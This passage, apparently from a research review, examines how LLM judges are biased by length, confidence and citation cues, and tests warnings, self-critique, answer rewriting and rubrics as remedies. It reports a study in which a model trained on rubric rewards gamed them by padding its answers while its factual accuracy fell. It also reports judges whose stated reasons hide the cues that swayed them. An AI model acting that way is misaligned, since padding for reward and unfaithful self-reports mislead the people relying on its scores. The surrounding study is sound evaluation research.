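RBD did clearly make Gemma less consistent when the researchers used it against position bias. They checked how often a judge gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places. Gemma did so in 83.7% of cases with the ordinary prompt and in 60.4% with RBD. Position bias was one of the four biases RBD was trained on, so unfamiliarity does not explain the drop.

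### How much the gains prove

The study's main weakness is that it does not report accuracy on the same pairs without the cue. For the older judges, such figures showed that RBD did more than remove bias. Without them, we can't tell whether Gemma's rise from 76.4% to 91.6% reflects less length bias, better arithmetic, or both.

Earlier research had argued that language models cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, which would make self-critique useless. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* replies that bias is a systematic preference, not an error of reasoning, and that the model can already judge fairly and only needs a prompt to do so. This is a reasonable answer for tone, but it is less convincing for the mathematics pairs, because a judge that picks the wrong number may not have done the calculation.

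Like the confidence pairs, the length pairs test only one direction. The short answer is always correct, so a remedy that made the judge favor short answers would look like a complete success. To rule this out, the researchers would need pairs in which the longer or more confident answer is correct, like Soumik's truncation pairs. A judge strictly told to ignore presentation may also become worse at picking the better answer when the gap in quality is moderate. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer cannot show whether this happens.

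The length pairs set a bare number against a full solution, but a preference for shown working, which many teachers share, is not quite a preference for length. In ordinary use, both answers would usually contain some reasoning. The confidence pairs have a smaller problem. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand, but in the one they publish, the supposedly hedged answer is a flat statement that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death. If other pairs are like this, the set is easier than it looks, which might partly explain Claude's 99%.

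All of these questions have a clear right answer. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not carry over to creative writing or open-ended conversation, where length often affects how good an answer is.

Both the warning and the critique prompt name the bias under test, but a developer grading real answers doesn't know in advance which bias will matter. The researchers therefore tried two variants of self-critique on Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the critic looked for "any systematic bias". In the other, it received definitions of all seven biases in the study but wasn't told which one applied.

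| What the critic is told | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No critique (ordinary prompt) | 94.0 | 99.0 |
| Look for any systematic bias | 94.8 | 99.2 |
| Definitions of all seven biases | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| The bias under test | 98.6 | 99.4 |

The researchers conclude that a general self-critique is nearly as effective as a specific one. For length bias, this is true of the list but not of the open-ended instruction. Claude gained 23 correct verdicts when the instruction named the bias, 19 with the list, and only four with the open-ended instruction. For confidence bias, the results are too close to the maximum score to tell whether the conclusion holds.

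This comparison also shows that extra reasoning is not enough. The open-ended critic could reason about the same problems at any length, but it still corrected very few errors. A critic looking for length bias can make an obvious check of whether the short answer might be right. Developers can easily apply this by listing the likely biases in the critique prompt. But the evidence comes from only one judge, the strongest of the three.

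### A one-line warning and step-by-step reasoning

EMBER avoids the one-direction problem because it adds hedges to correct and wrong answers alike. An appendix to *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports tests of two prompt changes with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The first added the sentence "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving," where epistemic markers are hedges and boosters. The second had the judge write out its reasoning along with its verdict.

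The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, with the gap for hedges calculated as before.

| Prompt | Both plain | Correct answer hedged | Wrong answer hedged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 23.5 |
| One-line warning | 88.3 | 74.1 | 94.6 | 20.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.8 | 87.1 | 97.1 | 10.0 |

The warning narrowed the gap by 3 points without changing accuracy on plain pairs, so the improvement, though small, reflects less bias rather than better judging overall. The warning doesn't explain what epistemic markers are or in which direction they might mislead the judge, so a clearer one could well do more.

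When the correct answer was hedged, the judge's accuracy fell by 7.7 points with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 16.5 without it. Part of this improvement comes from better judging overall, since accuracy on plain pairs rose by 6.3 points, and a judge that can work out the right answer has less need to rely on tone.

These results agree with the newer study that reasoning helps and that warnings help somewhat with tone. The results from EMBER's pointwise part agree less well. In that part, the judge sees one answer to a trivia question and the reference answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. EMBER tested the two prompts on 1,000 answers from GPT-4, of which 844 were correct. The next table shows the percentage of those correct answers that the judge accepted.

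| Prompt | Plain | Hedged | Loss from hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 91.8 | 3.0 |
| One-line warning | 93.6 | 89.3 | 4.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93.6 | 80.0 | 13.6 |

Both changes made the penalty on hedged answers larger. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 rejected about 115 more correct answers when they were hedged, compared with about 25 more under the ordinary prompt. The researchers write that both methods improve robustness, and for pairwise comparison they do, but on these correct answers they reduced it. Reasoning worked better on the 156 wrong answers. The judge rejected 78.2% of those without hedging, up from 67.9%, and hedging changed its accuracy by less than under the ordinary prompt.

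The study doesn't explain the reversal. One possible explanation is that a judge that reasons step by step takes hedges literally. It may read "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and decide that the question has gone unanswered. In a pairwise comparison it must still choose one of the two answers, so the objection affects the verdict less. This is a guess, and the result comes from a single 2024 model, but anyone who uses step-by-step reasoning in pointwise scoring should first check how the judge treats correct answers with hedges.

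### Whether judges report what influenced them

Self-critique assumes that a model can recognise when a cue has influenced its verdict. People who audit judges often make a related assumption, that a biased judge's explanation will reveal the bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this second assumption on six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku.

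The researchers took 100 pairs of factual explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of creative texts, and attached an invented label to each text. For example, one text might be labeled as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped between viewings, and gave its choice and a brief reason each time. They measured how much the swap changed the judge's choices and how often it mentioned the label in its reasons.

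The labels often had a large effect that the judges' reasons didn't mention. On the creative texts, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned dates. On the factual explanations, the swap produced a 30-point shift for GPT-4o, whose reasons never mentioned dates either. Qwen3-235B cited the date in 57% of its reasons on the factual pairs, where the shift was 32 points, but in only 5% on the creative texts, where the shift was 29 points.

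A judge can also mention a cue that has little effect on its choices. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its reasons on the factual pairs, but swapping them changed its choices by only 3 points. Whether a judge's reasons mention a cue therefore doesn't reliably show whether the cue affected its choice.

These cues are labels about the author or the date, so the result is only indirect evidence about length and tone. The judges also gave short reasons after choosing, and a long chain of reasoning before the verdict might reveal more. But the influence of length could be even harder to spot than that of a date. A judge that favours a long answer can call it "more detailed", as GPT-3.5 did in the repetitive-list test, and that looks like a good reason.

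The critic in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* never sees an explanation from the judge, so a misleading one cannot fool it. Its difficulty is that it has to decide why the judge made a choice when all it has is the choice. The study's results on authority bias show how this can go wrong. In those pairs the wrong answer cites invented or misleading research, while the correct one is plain or casual. Under the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of 500 wrong. A warning corrected 62 of these errors, and self-critique only 28. (The warning must also have introduced about three new errors, since Claude's final score was 90.6%.)

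In one pair, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The correct answer was that no link exists, followed by "not totally sure though", so this pair also tests confidence bias. The wrong answer cited the paper as having documented a link with vaccination. In its critique, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing. It then reasoned that the judge had probably chosen the wrong answer because it was relevant, not because it sounded authoritative. Claude found no bias and let the verdict stand.

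According to the researchers, this was the typical failure on authority pairs. The critic already had the information it needed to correct the verdict, but the prompt asked about the judge's motive. Asking whether the chosen answer was true might have caught the error and would not require the model to know what had influenced it. None of these studies compared the two questions.

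## What is lost when a judge is told to ignore presentation

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) introduces a benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, to test whether a judge told to ignore presentation still notices smaller differences in quality. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer cannot test this.

Their cue is citation-like display rather than length or confidence. It includes source titles, bracketed references, retrieved snippets and statements that look like verification. Like length and confidence, it can be empty decoration or a sign of better work.

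### Equal pairs, wrong answers and moderate gaps

Every pair in the benchmark has a plain answer and a cited one, and in equal pairs the two have the same content. For example, when the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, both answers are yes and give the same facts, but one repeats its source sentences in a citation block. The researchers built 400 equal pairs, half from HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and half from FinQA (calculations with financial data). They added 1,000 pairs in which the presentation differs more naturally.

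In another 150 pairs, the researchers made one answer wrong by changing its final answer, for example from yes to no. The wrong answer usually has the citations, but in some pairs the correct one does.

The remaining pairs test resolution, the ability to pick the better answer when the gap is real but moderate. In the moderate pairs, 100 from HotpotQA and 50 from FinQA, both answers reach the correct conclusion, but the cited one leaves out a step, which in FinQA is part of the arithmetic. For example, both answers to a HotpotQA question about where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled give Coahuila, Mexico. The plain answer gives evidence about a group called the Mascogos and explains their connection to the Black Seminoles, but the cited answer omits the connection. Another 100 "soft" pairs differ only in that the plain answer is slightly more specific.

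Two graduate students checked 400 of the pairs without knowing which verdict the researchers expected. They both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 moderate HotpotQA pairs and agreed on a tie in the other nine. In the soft pairs, they both preferred the plain answer only once. They agreed that 183 of 200 natural pairs were equivalent. Two other annotators checked the FinQA pairs and agreed on the better answer in 49 of 50.

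On an equal pair, a tie is the right verdict because there is nothing to choose between. On a moderate pair, a tie discards a difference that people can see, and this affects how models rank. Suppose model X is moderately better than model Y on 30 of 100 questions and equal on the rest. If a win counts as one point and a tie as half, X should score 65%. If the judge recognises only a share r of the moderate gaps and declares a tie on the others, then

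X's score = 50% + 15% × r

X scores 60.7% when r = 0.715 but 50.3% when r = 0.02, where the two models look equally good. At r = 0.02, the judge would still get a perfect result on a test made up only of equal pairs.

### Five levels of strictness

Zhao and colleagues gave the judges five versions of the prompt.

| Level | What the prompt tells the judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | Choose the better answer overall, or a tie if they are equally good. |
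| 1 | Choose the better answer, but not merely because it looks cited or sourced. |
| 2 | Ignore citations, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information. |
| 3 | Judge correctness first. If both answers are equally correct, use completeness of support or specificity of reasoning to decide, but not citations, length or polish. |
| 4 | Prefer an answer only if it is more correct. If the final answers match, declare a tie even when the support or reasoning differs. |

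Level 3 still lets a judge base its verdict on a missing step, but level 4 forbids it, so a judge that declares a tie on a moderate pair at level 4 is following instructions. The researchers describe level 4 as a stress test and don't recommend it as a prompt for ordinary use.

### Less bias, but more ties

The stricter prompts removed the bias. On the equal HotpotQA pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons with the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. With the strict prompt, all three declared a tie every time. On the soft pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the cited and slightly less specific answer 50.5% of the time at level 0. At level 1, the rate fell to 0% for all three judges.

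The judges could also still recognise clear errors. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy of at least 93.0% on pairs with one wrong answer, but that figure comes from a two-call rewriting procedure, discussed below, not from level 4. The results for the strict prompts are in the supplementary files.

The moderate pairs show what is lost. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each judge chose the better answer on the HotpotQA pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The last two judges are open-weight models.

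| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |

Almost all the other verdicts were ties. No judge chose the worse answer in more than 2% of comparisons at any level.

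Claude's 71.5% at level 3 is more worrying than GPT-5.5's more dramatic 2.0% at level 4, which mainly shows that the model followed instructions. The level 3 prompt explicitly allowed Claude to prefer the answer with more complete support, yet Claude declared a tie in 28.5% of comparisons. In those cases it overcorrected, ignoring a difference it was still supposed to consider.

The annotators saw no difference in nine of the 100 pairs, so some ties would be justified, but Claude's ties were mostly on other pairs. At level 3, it declared a tie on 42 pairs, a count that apparently includes any pair with a tie in at least one order. The annotators had called only five of those 42 a tie, compared with the four or so expected if the 42 had been picked at random. DeepSeek did little better, with the annotators agreeing on five of its 33 ties.

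The size of the loss also depends on the task. On the FinQA pairs at level 3, Claude still chose the better answer 94% of the time, while DeepSeek fell to 46%. With reworded level 2 and level 3 prompts, Claude still chose the better answer in 91% to 95% of comparisons on these pairs. When told to declare a tie whenever the final answers matched, it did so every time. The most important factor was whether the prompt allowed the quality of the reasoning to break a tie.

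In the moderate pairs, as in the length and confidence pairs used to test warnings, the better answer is always the plain one. All five judges scored at least 99.5% on the moderate pairs at level 0, so a stricter prompt had almost no bias to remove and could only do harm. Moderate pairs in which the better answer has the citations would show whether the warnings also do some good.

On these figures, level 1 looks like the best of the five prompts. It eliminated wins for the cited answer on the soft pairs and kept at least 96.5% of correct choices on the moderate ones. The published tables don't include level 1 results for the equal pairs, where the bias was strongest, so this prompt may not be enough there.

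### Whether the same happens with length and confidence

TraceJudgeBench points to a risk in instructions about length and confidence, but does not measure it. Levels 2 to 4 mention length only alongside citations and polish, so the results cannot isolate its effect.

Length does not explain the preference for cited answers either. In one control, the researchers added filler to an answer without adding citations, and the padded answer lost between 92.2% and 99.8% of comparisons, depending on the judge. Those losses may be fair, since filler makes an answer worse. But a judge that already penalizes padding needs little reminding that longer answers aren't necessarily better, and the reminder might lead it to penalize useful detail too.

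No published study appears to have told a judge to ignore length or hedges and then measured its verdicts on pairs with a real but moderate gap in quality. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) nevertheless advises developers to tell the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or to cut the longer answer to the length of the shorter one plus 20%. In a typical truncation pair from Soumik's dataset, that cut would shorten the complete answer from about 485 words to 218, removing much of what made it better.

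Some loss is likely, because a judge that became wary of long answers would mark down many of the most complete ones. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers to the same question tended to score higher with all six of its judges, with median correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But two groups of answer sheets had almost equal average scores (0.875 and 0.868), even though the answers in one were 2.3 times as long as those in the other. The judges were rewarding answers that met more of the grading criteria, and within a question those answers also tended to be longer.

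The closest test of prompted judges is Soumik's truncation test, in which the longer answer really is more complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 25 out of 25 to 22 with a prompt that combined a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. The test ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed, so some of the three errors may be ties. But the prompt did not tell the judge to ignore length, so the result is not evidence about such an instruction.

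Reward models provide clearer evidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics. For each problem, they paired a wrong solution first with a correct one (171 words on average) and then with a wordier version of the correct one (477 words on average). The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
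|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model has ordinary length bias, but the four newer ones are biased against longer answers. The researchers point out that the newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Fein and colleagues note that *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect. The small model that wrote the wordy solutions may have introduced a few mistakes, but those would hardly explain a 25-point drop. Overcorrection on length is therefore a real problem in trained models, but it is still unknown whether a sentence in a prompt can cause it.

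Discounting cues other than presentation, such as authority, can also discard useful information. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added an authority cue to Claude Sonnet 4.6's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. The cue turned 18% of the judge's correct verdicts into wrong ones, but it also corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts. After the researchers gave the judge rules for checking claims, these figures fell to 8% and 13%. Both fell by a little more than half, so the rules made the judge discount the cue whether or not it was misleading.

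### Rewriting answers into a neutral record

A developer can remove presentation from the answers before the judge sees them, instead of telling the judge to ignore it. Zhao and colleagues' version of this, TRACE, uses two model calls for each comparison.

In the first call, the model reads both answers and turns each into a record with fixed fields:

- the final answer
- the facts that support it
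- the reasoning that links those facts to the answer
- any missing or weakened support
- any unsupported claims
- any remaining uncertainty

The model leaves out source titles, bracketed citations, document labels and anything that shows how many sources the answer had. In the second call, the judge receives only the question and the two records. It compares how correct they are, how complete their support is and how specific their reasoning is, and declares a tie if they are equally good.

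For the Black Seminoles question, both records would give Coahuila as the final answer. The record of the cited answer would also include a note that the link between the Mascogos and the Black Seminoles is missing, which would give the judge a reason to prefer the plain answer. The citation block would be removed so that it could not distract the judge.

With this procedure, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons on the moderate HotpotQA pairs. On the FinQA pairs, the three commercial judges did so in 98% to 100%. The commercial judges also declared a tie in every comparison of equal pairs. The contents of the record matter, because an earlier version was designed only to preserve correctness and could lose the details about support that separate the answers in a moderate pair.

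The researchers also compared two versions of a question-answering system that differed only in whether they displayed citations. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited version in 371 of 400 comparisons. After rewriting, it declared a tie in all 400. DeepSeek showed hardly any bias with the plain prompt, choosing the cited version four times and the uncited one once. After rewriting, it chose the cited version 23 times and the uncited one five times. So rewriting can introduce a small preference, perhaps because the first call does not always describe equivalent answers consistently.

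TRACE uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much. At GPT-5.5's prices during the study, 1,000 comparisons cost $18.60 to $21.60 with TRACE and roughly $3.60 with single calls. The cost probably rises faster than the token count because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.

A more serious objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that the first call does part of the grading. To fill in the field for missing support, the model has to detect that a step is missing, and the missing step is the only real difference between the answers in a moderate pair. The second call mostly just has to compare an empty field with a filled one. The high scores show that the two calls work in combination, but not that judging neutral records is better than judging the original answers. The form may also suit these pairs unusually well, because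 it has a field for the defect that the researchers created. A fairer test would include defects for which the record has no field, such as a poorly chosen example.

On the moderate HotpotQA pairs, the level 1 prompt scored between 96.5% and 100%, the same range as TRACE, with only a single call. TRACE's clearest advantage is on the equal pairs, where it produced only ties without the losses that came with the strict prompts.

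For length bias, rewriting should help most against padding. If an answer makes the same point three times, the record can list it once. Rewriting would help less against a preference for answers with more information, because an answer with more claims would still produce a longer record. Rewriting also would not correct a false claim. If the wrong Everest answer gives two false reasons for its conclusion, the first call might mistakenly record them as supporting facts.

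### What would be lost without hedges

The same method could remove hedges and boosters. If the judge only has to decide which answer is correct, this seems harmless and might help. In the Everest example, removing "I think, but I'm not certain" would leave the judge to compare a correct answer with a wrong one, both stated plainly.

The loss appears when the judge is also supposed to value honesty about uncertainty. Fein and colleagues set out how a capable reward model should rank four kinds of answer. If C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, U is an expression of uncertainty and r is the score, then

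r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

Removing the hedges makes a hedged correct answer (C + U) identical to an unhedged correct answer (C), and a hedged incorrect answer (I + U) identical to an unhedged incorrect answer (I). The judge can still prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, but it can no longer prefer an incorrect answer that includes a warning to one that doesn't.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A's answers express certainty when they are right and doubt when they are wrong, while model B's answers always express certainty. If readers behaved like the participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues, they would rely on about three of A's 30 wrong answers and nearly 27 of B's. A judge that saw only answers stripped of this wording would rate the two models as equal. The difference in how many wrong answers readers rely on would be smaller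 with real models, which also hedge many correct answers and sound certain in many wrong ones.

Some expressions of uncertainty are part of the answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) asked Llama 4 Maverick to estimate, from a statement's wording, how likely its author thought it was to be true. The model gave "almost certain" a higher probability than "probably not" or "unlikely". Deleting such words can change the meaning, as when an engineer writes that a bridge is unlikely to hold and removing "unlikely" reverses the warning. A model that rewrites answers would have to distinguish doubt about an answer from an answer that is about probability.

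TRACE's field for remaining uncertainty suggests a compromise. The record could state the author's confidence in a standard form, such as low, medium or high. A developer could hide that field when the judge decides which answer is correct, and show it when the judge decides which answer serves the reader better. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Fein and colleagues showed how easily such a correction can go too far. They attached low, medium or high confidence labels to answers and checked which label each reward model preferred. They then measured the correlation between that preference and whether the model could identify the correct answer. A correlation of 0 means that the preferred label does not help predict correctness. They subtracted the part of the model's internal activity that represents the confidence label, varying the strength of the subtraction.

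| Reward model | No removal | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but eliminated most of it for Skywork-Llama-8B. A developer who tuned the correction on Skywork-Qwen-8B would choose full strength, and using that setting on Skywork-Llama-8B would make its preferences about confidence less informative than before.

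## Scoring against a rubric

A developer can change what the judge has to decide instead of rewriting the answers. With a rubric, the judge scores each answer on several narrower criteria rather than starting from one broad question, such as which answer is better. The final result comes from those scores.

### Criteria, scales and totals

A general rubric applies the same criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, to every question. A question-specific rubric lists what an answer to one particular question should contain or avoid. For the Everest question, the items might be:

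- gives a boiling point of about 70 °C
- explains that lower air pressure lowers the boiling point
- does not claim that water always boils at 100 °C

General criteria often come with a scale, such as 1 to 5, because qualities like clarity vary by degree. Question-specific items are more often yes/no.

The judge can then weigh the criteria as it sees fit and give a free overall verdict, or a program can calculate a total. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses a calculated total. Physicians wrote separate yes/no items for each conversation, worth between −10 and +10 points each. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the rule:

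score = points of all items met ÷ sum of the positive points available

Negative totals count as zero. Suppose the items are worth +10, +6, +4 and −5, where the last describes a harmful error. An answer that meets the 10-point and 4-point items but also makes the error scores (10 + 4 − 5) / 20 = 0.45.

A rubric could weaken both biases because it has no items for length or tone. On the three Everest items, the short, hedged answer earns two points out of three and the long, confident one earns none. Calculating the total also stops the judge from forgiving a factual error because the answer is impressive overall, which it could still do if it chose the verdict freely.

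*ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that adding up the item scores assumes that the items contribute independently. But a judge that scores several criteria at once may let one impression affect them all. If it takes off one point each for accuracy, clarity and depth because an answer contains a hedge, the total counts the same bias three times.

### How length gets back in

Suppose two answers correctly explain why bread dough rises. The concise one states that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps. The padded one makes the same point three times in different words and adds a paragraph on the history of baking. A judge scores both from 1 to 5 on five general criteria.

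| Criterion | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 |
| Relevance | 5 | 4 |
| Completeness | 3 | 5 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 |
| Reasoning depth | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 23 |

The padded answer loses a point each for relevance and clarity, but gains two each for completeness and depth. Those gains are mistakes, since repetition and history don't explain the rising any further. Without these mistakes, the judge would give the padded answer 3 for both criteria and a total of 19. Here the rubric only moves length bias into the two criteria where longer text is most easily mistaken for better text. These criteria also overlap, so the judge counts the same impression twice. Without the depth criterion, the answers tie at 18.

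Adding a criterion for concision can reverse the result. If the concise answer scores 5 on it and the padded one scores 2, the concise answer wins 26 to 25. If their concision scores differed by only two points, the answers would tie.

Changing the weights can also reverse it. If w is the weight of each criterion, then

padded total − concise total = 2 × (w for completeness + w for depth) − (w for relevance + w for clarity)

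With all weights equal to 1, the concise answer loses by 2 points. Halving the weights for completeness and depth produces a tie, and reducing them further makes the concise answer win. Giving accuracy more weight doesn't change the difference because both answers score 5 for accuracy.

If the longer answer does add something useful, such as why warmth speeds up the process and why kneading matters, the same scores of 21 and 23 would be fair. The concision criterion would then turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. No set of weights can distinguish these two cases, so the judge has to do it when scoring completeness, by checking whether the extra text adds anything useful.

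### The communication-systems study

Testing whether a rubric reduces length bias requires scoring the same plain and padded answers with and without it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to have done this in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three smaller open models that their developers had trained as judges. The paper's motivating examples are chatbots for telecom customers and assistants for network engineers, but the test questions are general.

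The researchers started with 142 questions and kept the 50 whose answers GPT-4o had scored highest. For each question, GPT-4o wrote 11 altered answers, each meant to trigger one bias. The alterations were extra length, needlessly rich detail, spelled-out reasoning, emotional tone, appeals to authority, factual errors, gender cues, other demographic cues, claims of popularity, irrelevant details and a claimed source for the answer. The judges scored every answer from 1 to 10 using a detailed rubric prompt that listed criteria and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

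With this prompt, GPT-4o gave the unaltered answers an average of 9.12 and the lengthened ones 8.78. It gave answers with false or irrelevant appeals to authority 3.94 and those with factual errors 4.00. Factual errors also sharply lowered the average scores from GPT-5.1, from 9.20 to 3.38, and Claude, from 8.96 to 3.22. Gao and colleagues conclude that a judge with a suitable prompt can tell informative content from verbosity.

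These scores do not show that the rubric was responsible, because the study reports no scores for the same altered answers without it. The judges might have marked the lengthened answers down anyway. The chosen questions also left little room for length bias to appear, since answers that already averaged 9.12 out of 10 could gain little from padding.

GPT-4o was supposed to revise each altered answer until, acting as the judge, it gave the answer at least 9. In the main test, however, it gave some types of altered answers an average of about 4. The rubric might explain the drop if the filter used a simpler prompt, but the study does not state which prompt the filter used.

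The researchers compared the rubric with a minimal prompt, "Please score this answer from 1 to 10", on a different set of answers. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on 50 unaltered answers and another on 50 altered ones, then had both answer questions from three benchmarks. The table gives GPT-4o's average scores.

| Benchmark and prompt | Trained on unaltered answers | Trained on altered answers | Gap |
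|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, minimal | 7.45 | 7.04 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro, rubric | 6.84 | 6.60 | 0.24 |
| GPQA, minimal | 5.64 | 5.22 | 0.42 |
| GPQA, rubric | 5.43 | 4.62 | 0.81 |
| JudgeLM validation set, minimal | 8.18 | 7.78 | 0.40 |
| JudgeLM validation set, rubric | 7.97 | 6.80 | 1.17 |

The rubric made GPT-4o stricter with both models. The gap between them widened on two benchmarks and narrowed on the third. This pattern fits neither a steady reduction in bias nor the researchers' statement that the relative penalty stays stable across prompts. A wider gap could also mean that the rubric helped GPT-4o detect real differences in quality. The altered training answers mixed different kinds of bias, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. Because the rubric prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, any effect could come from the reasoning.

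The study therefore doesn't show that the rubric reduces length bias. It provides even less evidence about confidence bias, since none of the 11 alterations makes an answer sound surer without changing anything else. Soumik tested a five-criterion rubric on padded pairs, and the results appear below with the other remedies.

### Yes/no items and longer answers

Question-specific items can still favor longer answers, even though the judge only checks for particular points instead of assessing a vague criterion such as completeness. An extra sentence may satisfy another item, and it doesn't lower the score unless some item penalizes it. A model without access to the list therefore scores best by mentioning everything that might be on it.

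In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when rubric items are used as a training reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical questions. For each answer, a grader marked the items on the question's rubric as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of items met. In the run described here, the grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 92% of items.

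During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers classified about 13,000 items from 500 rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as at least three symptoms of a disease. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. The trained model met more of the items about what to include (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those about what to avoid (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

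Mahmoud and colleagues also compared successive versions of the model's answers to the same question. Longer versions tended to meet more of the rubric items on including content (correlation 0.53), but length was not correlated with meeting the items on avoiding errors. They stress that these are correlations and that they did not test what happens when the weights change.

They then checked whether the longer answers were better. When the panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The next table shows the panel's average ratings without the question-specific rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last two columns come from repeating the comparison on HealthBench conversations.

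| Quality | Medical test: original | Medical test: trained | HealthBench: original | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The researchers call this second kind of judging rubric-free, but the judges still scored five listed qualities before giving an overall verdict at their own discretion. In effect, the study compares a question-specific yes/no rubric with a calculated total against a general rubric that includes conciseness. The general prompt also included an instruction to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which may explain some of the reversal. No people rated the answers, so the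 study can't show which kind of rubric is closer to what readers want.

Factual correctness dropped mainly because the longer answers made more claims, and so more false ones. As the model's answers met more of the items that ask for content, the number of false claims rose (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not change (−0.01).

On HealthBench, the trained model's answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and their overall rating fell less. Mahmoud and colleagues link these weaker effects to HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5% of its weight goes to avoiding unwanted content. But the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their balance can't explain why its answers grew less there. To test the idea, someone would have to train one model on balanced rubrics and another on less balanced ones.

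A less accurate grader makes this problem worse. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in the medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited items early on and 65% later. In some of these cases the answer met only part of the item, and in others it only touched on the right topic. An answer that touches on many topics gives such a grader more chances to make this mistake.

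The *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives an idea of how much length can contribute to a benchmark score. The report (2026) describes a medical model from the Korean company NAVER, which trained it partly with rubric rewards. On HealthBench Hard, a difficult part of the benchmark, the developers also give scores with a length adjustment:

adjusted score = score − 0.00784 × (characters − 2,000)

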